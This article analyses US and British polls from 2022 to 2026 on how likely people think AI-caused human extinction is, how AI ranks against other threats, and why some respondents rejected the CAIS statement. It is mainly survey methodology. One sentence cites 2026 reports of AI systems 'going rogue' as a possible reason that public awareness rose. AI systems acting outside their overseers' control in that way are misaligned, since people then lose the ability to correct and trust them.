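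Williams, in a post written with the institute, describes its public sample as college graduates, largely from the UK and the US, so it is also not a sample of Americans. They answered in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. The difference between their 2% and the 15% in Rethink Priorities' June poll could be due to the respondents, the date or the other questions in the survey. The June respondents may also have read the CAIS statement before giving their estimates. None of this affects the comparison between 2% and 1 in 30 million, because the same group gave both answers.

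Rethink Priorities cautioned that people may not understand what the probabilities they give imply, and that answers could be "very susceptible" to the wording of the question and the available options. It suggested asking about a range of threats in the same way, to see how AI compares and how well calibrated people's estimates are.

The 15% median fits the answers people gave in words. If the risk were the same every year from 2023, a 15% chance of extinction by 2100 would mean about a 2% chance within 10 years and a 10% chance within 50. It would be natural to call a 2% chance "not at all likely" and a 10% chance "only slightly likely". In April, the middle respondent chose "not at all likely" for 10 years and was on the border between the two answers for 50.

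However, people use phrases like "not at all likely" loosely. In April, 46% said that extinction within 50 years was "not at all likely", but in June only 13% put the chance by 2100 at exactly zero. The extra 27 years and the change of sample may explain some of the difference, but many people who call extinction "not at all likely" would probably give a number above zero, and perhaps well above it. Karger recounts that Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, was asked on a *New York Times* podcast about the chance that AI would cause human extinction. Khan said she was optimistic, and when pressed on whether that meant no chance at all, she said it was not zero but maybe 15%. She meant this as a low number, and it is the same as the June median.

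The June figures are decent evidence that most Americans thought extinction from AI was unlikely but possible, though they are poor evidence that the typical American would act as if there were a 15% chance of everyone dying.

### Likelihood since 2023

In 2026, 27% of registered voters told The Argument that AI was likely to make humanity extinct. The figure was 44% in YouGov's 2023 poll, but the two polls differed in wording and population, so the gap isn't good evidence that fewer Americans now hold this view.

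Rethink Priorities does not appear to have asked Americans for a percentage again. In the summer of 2024, it asked about 1,500 British adults to name likely causes of extinction, but acknowledged that this could not show how likely they thought each one was. It still cited the 15% from June 2023 as a probability. It is therefore unclear whether AI's rapid progress since then has changed how likely Americans think extinction is.

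## How AI ranked against nuclear war, climate change, asteroids and pandemics

In April, Rethink Priorities also asked people to pick the most likely cause of human extinction from a list. AI came last of the five named threats.

| Most likely cause of extinction | April poll |
|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 42% |
| Climate change | 27% |
| Asteroid impact | 9% |
| Pandemic | 8% |
| AI | 4% |

Elsey and Moss give the figures for nuclear war, pandemics and AI in their text. The figures for climate change and asteroids come from a reader's comment on the forum version of the report, which lists all five, and they fit the order that Elsey and Moss describe. The shares add up to 90%, so about 10% of adults presumably chose an answer that named no particular threat. A sample of 2,400 is large enough to distinguish 4% from 8%, but not 8% from 9%.

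### Party differences

Democrats and Republicans differed most over climate change, which Democrats picked far more often. Republicans were more likely to pick nuclear war, and independents were in between. An estimated 3% of Democrats and 6% of Republicans picked AI. Men differed from women in much the same way as Republicans differed from Democrats.

The gap between Republicans and Democrats on AI may come mostly from their views on climate change. Respondents who picked climate change could not also pick AI, and Elsey and Moss suggest that some Republicans who passed over climate change chose AI instead. If, hypothetically, 50% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans had picked climate change, nearly equal shares of the rest would have picked AI, at 6% of Democrats (3 out of 50) and 7% of Republicans (6 out of 90).

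YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an August poll in which people could choose up to three causes, shows a similar pattern. Climate change was the choice of 56% of Democrats and 12% of Republicans, while 12% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans chose AI. The six-point gap on AI could be due to chance in groups of this size. When YouGov asks about AI by itself, the order is reversed. By September 2026, liberals were much more likely than conservatives to be concerned about AI ending the human race.

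In the forum comments, a co-author of the April report suggested that some respondents may have been signalling loyalty. They may have named what they think everyone should worry about now, or what a good person on their side is supposed to pick, without working out what is most likely to kill everyone. This is plausible, but the poll can't test it, because Democrats and Republicans also sincerely disagree about how dangerous climate change is, and that would produce the same answers.

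### What a single pick leaves out

Asking people to pick one threat records only their first choice. Suppose ten people estimate the chance of extinction from each of the five threats, and each gives 20% to the threat they think most likely, 15% to AI and 5% to each of the other three. Four put nuclear war first, three climate change, two a pandemic and one an asteroid. Nobody picks AI, even though it has the highest average estimate.

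| Threat (invented example) | Share who pick it | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 40% | 11% |
| Climate change | 30% | 9.5% |
| Pandemic | 20% | 8% |
| Asteroid impact | 10% | 6.5% |
| AI | 0% | 15% |

In this example, all ten people rank AI second, so nobody picks it as the most likely threat. Yet AI has the highest average estimate, and for each other threat, at least six of the ten people think AI is more likely. The 4% who picked AI in April are therefore compatible with the median estimate of 15% in June.

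The reader who listed the April figures compared them with forecasts from Metaculus, a website where people estimate the chances of future events. The forecasts were 46% for AI, 31% for nuclear war, 28% for engineered pandemics, 14% for natural pandemics and 7% for climate change. The reader was struck by how far the public's answers differed from these forecasts, with a gap of 42 percentage points for AI.

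One of the report's authors asked whether the Metaculus figures were chances of being picked as the top risk. The reader said no, but thought the figures were still fairly comparable because the Metaculus questions took the form "if there is a global catastrophe, will X be the cause?" The author still objected to comparing the raw percentages, and added that a catastrophe is not the same as extinction.

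The 4% is the share of Americans who picked AI, while the 46% is the probability forecast on Metaculus, so the two aren't directly comparable. If every American had agreed exactly with Metaculus, 100% of them would have picked AI, not 46%, because it had the highest forecast. The Metaculus figures also add up to 126%, so they can't be shares of a single total.

It makes more sense to compare the ranks, as the author went on to do. AI ranked first on Metaculus and last among the public. The author noted that even this comparison is uncertain, because many people might have had AI as their second choice.

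### What other formats found

YouGov's April 2023 poll avoided this problem by having people rate nine causes separately. AI came fifth for concern, at 46%, behind nuclear weapons and world war (66% each), a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%), and ahead of causes such as an act of God (42%) and an asteroid (37%). For likelihood, AI came seventh, at 44%, ahead of only a global inability to have children (36%) and an alien invasion (25%).

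More people said that an asteroid was likely to cause human extinction than said the same of AI, but fewer were concerned about extinction by asteroid. The likelihood question had no time limit, so someone could expect an asteroid to hit eventually without worrying about it.

AI was close behind nuclear weapons as a concern among younger adults but far behind among older ones. It concerned 60% of adults under 30 and 30% of those 65 and older, while concern about nuclear weapons did not vary with age.

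Separate ratings also have a weakness, because people can say they are concerned about every cause. A quarter of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about aliens ending humanity, and one in ten were concerned about all nine causes. In August 2025, when YouGov let people choose only three causes, 2% chose aliens. Fear of aliens is unlikely to have fallen that much in two years, so the drop must be mostly due to the change in format.

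AI Impacts reports that 56% of respondents to Public First's March 2023 poll were worried about AI, but it ranked sixth of seven dangers over the next 50 years. AI ranked last for the risk of causing a breakdown in civilization, and 28% thought this risk was real.

| Poll | Question | AI's share | AI's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First, March 2023 | worry about each danger | 56% | 6th of 7 |
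| YouGov, April 2023 | concern about each cause | 46% | 5th of 9 |
| YouGov, April 2023 | likelihood of each cause | 44% | 7th of 9 |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | single likeliest cause | 4% | 5th of 5 |
| YouGov, August 2025 | up to three likeliest causes | 16% | 5th of 11 |

The first four results come from within about a month of each other, so differences between the questions explain almost all of the fall from 56% to 4%. The rise from 4% to 16% is also to be expected when respondents can choose three answers instead of one.

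AI's low rank, at least in 2025, was not just a result of counting first choices. In the August 2025 poll, which let respondents choose more than one answer, 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change, 26% a pandemic, 22% an asteroid and 16% AI. If AI had been most people's second choice, well over half would have chosen it.

Six weeks later, AI was down to 12% and seventh place in YouGov's *The Rapture* (2025). Each poll had a margin of error of nearly four points, and several causes scored close to AI, so the change in rank means little. In the later poll, the question also came after ten others about God and the end of the world.

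People can pick a cause of extinction from a list without thinking it likely. About a third of Americans chose climate change in the two 2025 polls, but only a quarter called it a likely cause of extinction when they rated it by itself, according to YouGov's *Americans are more likely to think climate change will be harmful*. A similar share of registered voters, 27%, told The Argument in 2026 that extinction from AI was likely. So people choose climate change about twice as often as AI from lists, but appear to consider the two about equally likely when they rate each separately. This comparison is rough because the separate ratings come from different pollsters and populations.

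### Asking without a list

A list can also remind people of threats they would not have thought of. Rethink Priorities' *British public perception of existential risks* (2024) asked 1,452 adults in Great Britain to write down the three things they thought most likely to cause extinction in the next 100 years. A language model sorted the answers into categories, and the researchers checked its work. After weighting, 58% named climate change, 42% nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction, 37% pandemics, 25% cosmic events such as asteroids, and 9% AI.

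When YouGov let British people choose up to three causes from a list in 2023, 17% chose AI. That was almost twice the share in Rethink Priorities' own survey, which had no list. Rethink Priorities points out that YouGov's respondents chose only about two causes on average, while nearly everyone in its own survey named three, which should have made YouGov's figure for AI lower. Growing awareness of AI can't explain the difference either, because YouGov's survey came first. Rethink Priorities suggests that people may not think of AI until they see it on a list, or may leave it out for fear of looking silly.

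Voters for the right-wing party Reform UK tended to be the most likely to name AI. Rethink Priorities offers much the same explanation as it does for Republicans, that these voters rarely named climate change and so had room to name something else.

### Whether AI has moved up since 2023

The clearest evidence of change comes from the Existential Risk Observatory, which tracks public awareness of AI as an extinction risk. It has asked about 300 US adults on Prolific the same open-ended question five times, and counts how many include AI, robots or computers among the three causes of extinction they consider most likely.

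| Date | Named AI |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% |
| April 2023 | 12% |
| April 2024 | 15% |
| December 2025 | 24% |
| Later in 2026 | 34% |

The latest figure comes from 300 people, so its margin of error is about five points. The step from 12% to 15% could easily be chance, but the rise from 7% to 34% is too large for that. The Observatory thinks the 2026 jump may be due to faster progress in AI and that summer's widely reported incidents of AI systems going rogue.

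The trend in the Observatory's figures is more reliable than their level. The Observatory calls its method rough and says that some participants don't take the questions seriously. It doesn't mention weighting the answers. Its figure of 24% in December 2025 was well above the 12% to 16% that YouGov found using a list a few months earlier, although in Britain the list produced the higher figure. Prolific's members may think about AI more than other people do.

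People may name AI more often because it comes to mind more easily, not because they fear it more. The share naming AI in the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys had doubled by December 2025, but YouGov found no lasting rise in concern about AI ending the human race between April 2023 and spring 2026. A commenter on the Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* similarly objected that putting a risk in one's top three is weak evidence of how likely one thinks it is. The Observatory replied that it had also asked for probabilities, and that the two measures had usually moved together. But it trusted the probabilities less, because many people gave a number, sometimes a high one, without seeming to see AI as an extinction risk at all.

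YouGov does not appear to have published 2026 results for its three-choice question. The closest is a single-choice question in Ipsos' *World War III is Americans' new top apocalyptic worry*, in which 2% chose "killer robots" as their chief worry. This isn't comparable with the 4% from April 2023, because "killer robots" sounds like science fiction and the alternatives included the collapse of the US economy, which is a more immediate worry but would not cause human extinction.

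### Making AI a priority without ranking it first

In June 2023, 59% of Rethink Priorities' respondents agreed with the CAIS statement, which sets AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and 26% disagreed. Rethink Priorities also asked about support for the statement, which 58% supported and 22% opposed. AI Impacts lists two other polls from that summer that used the same statement. In YouGov's poll, 55% agreed and 18% disagreed, and in the AI Policy Institute's poll of voters, 70% agreed and 11% disagreed.

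This majority is consistent with the 4% who picked AI in April, because a person can think nuclear war is the most likely cause of extinction and still want governments to work on AI. Even if everyone who picked AI also agreed with the statement, about 55% of adults agreed with it without thinking AI was the most likely cause. Similarly, only 8% picked pandemics, but that doesn't imply that Americans don't want to prevent them.

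Respondents could also agree without having to give anything up for AI or choose between it and another problem. Rethink Priorities warns that people who agreed might not support specific policies to make AI a comparable priority, and that people who disagreed might still support some action against the risk.

To find out why people disagreed, Rethink Priorities recruited 1,101 new US respondents on Prolific, showed them the statement and asked them to explain their answer. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* analyses the comments of the 342 who disagreed. One researcher sorted the comments by theme, and a second reviewed and coded them again. A comment could count under several themes.

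| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not yet a threat | 21.6% |
| People will control AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of causing harm | 5.0% |
| The idea is science fiction | 2.9% |

Rethink Priorities did not weight these answers, so they describe the sample better than they describe the country.

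The most common reason for disagreeing with the statement was how it ranked AI against other risks. Many people objected to putting AI beside pandemics and nuclear war ("It's not nuclear war bad", as one wrote), and others brought up climate change. Some of them might have agreed with a statement that only called for reducing the risk from AI. The comparison shows how serious the signatories think the risk is, but people who reject the comparison may then reject the whole statement. Rethink Priorities raises the possibility of this backlash but can't tell whether it happened, since everyone saw the same wording.

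Among those who disagreed, 7.9% said both that other priorities mattered more and that AI was not yet a threat. This was the most common combination of reasons, and it suggests that some people ranked the risks by urgency. Many seemed to think it obvious that a danger that doesn't exist yet needs no attention now. They may have assumed there would be time to deal with it later, but few said so.

People don't always know why they hold an opinion, and Rethink Priorities cautions that some of the reasons respondents gave may be rationalizations. For example, someone who says that climate change is more urgent might still disagree if climate change were solved.

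Among people who disagreed with the CAIS statement, 43% of the younger half said that other priorities mattered more, compared with 28% of the older half (the median age was 30). Rethink Priorities had not planned this comparison, so it needs confirming. But it may help explain an oddity in the two main polls. Younger adults were more inclined than older ones to think AI could cause extinction, yet in June those aged 18 to 24 disagreed with the statement more than any other age group. They may have taken the risk from AI seriously but considered climate change more serious.
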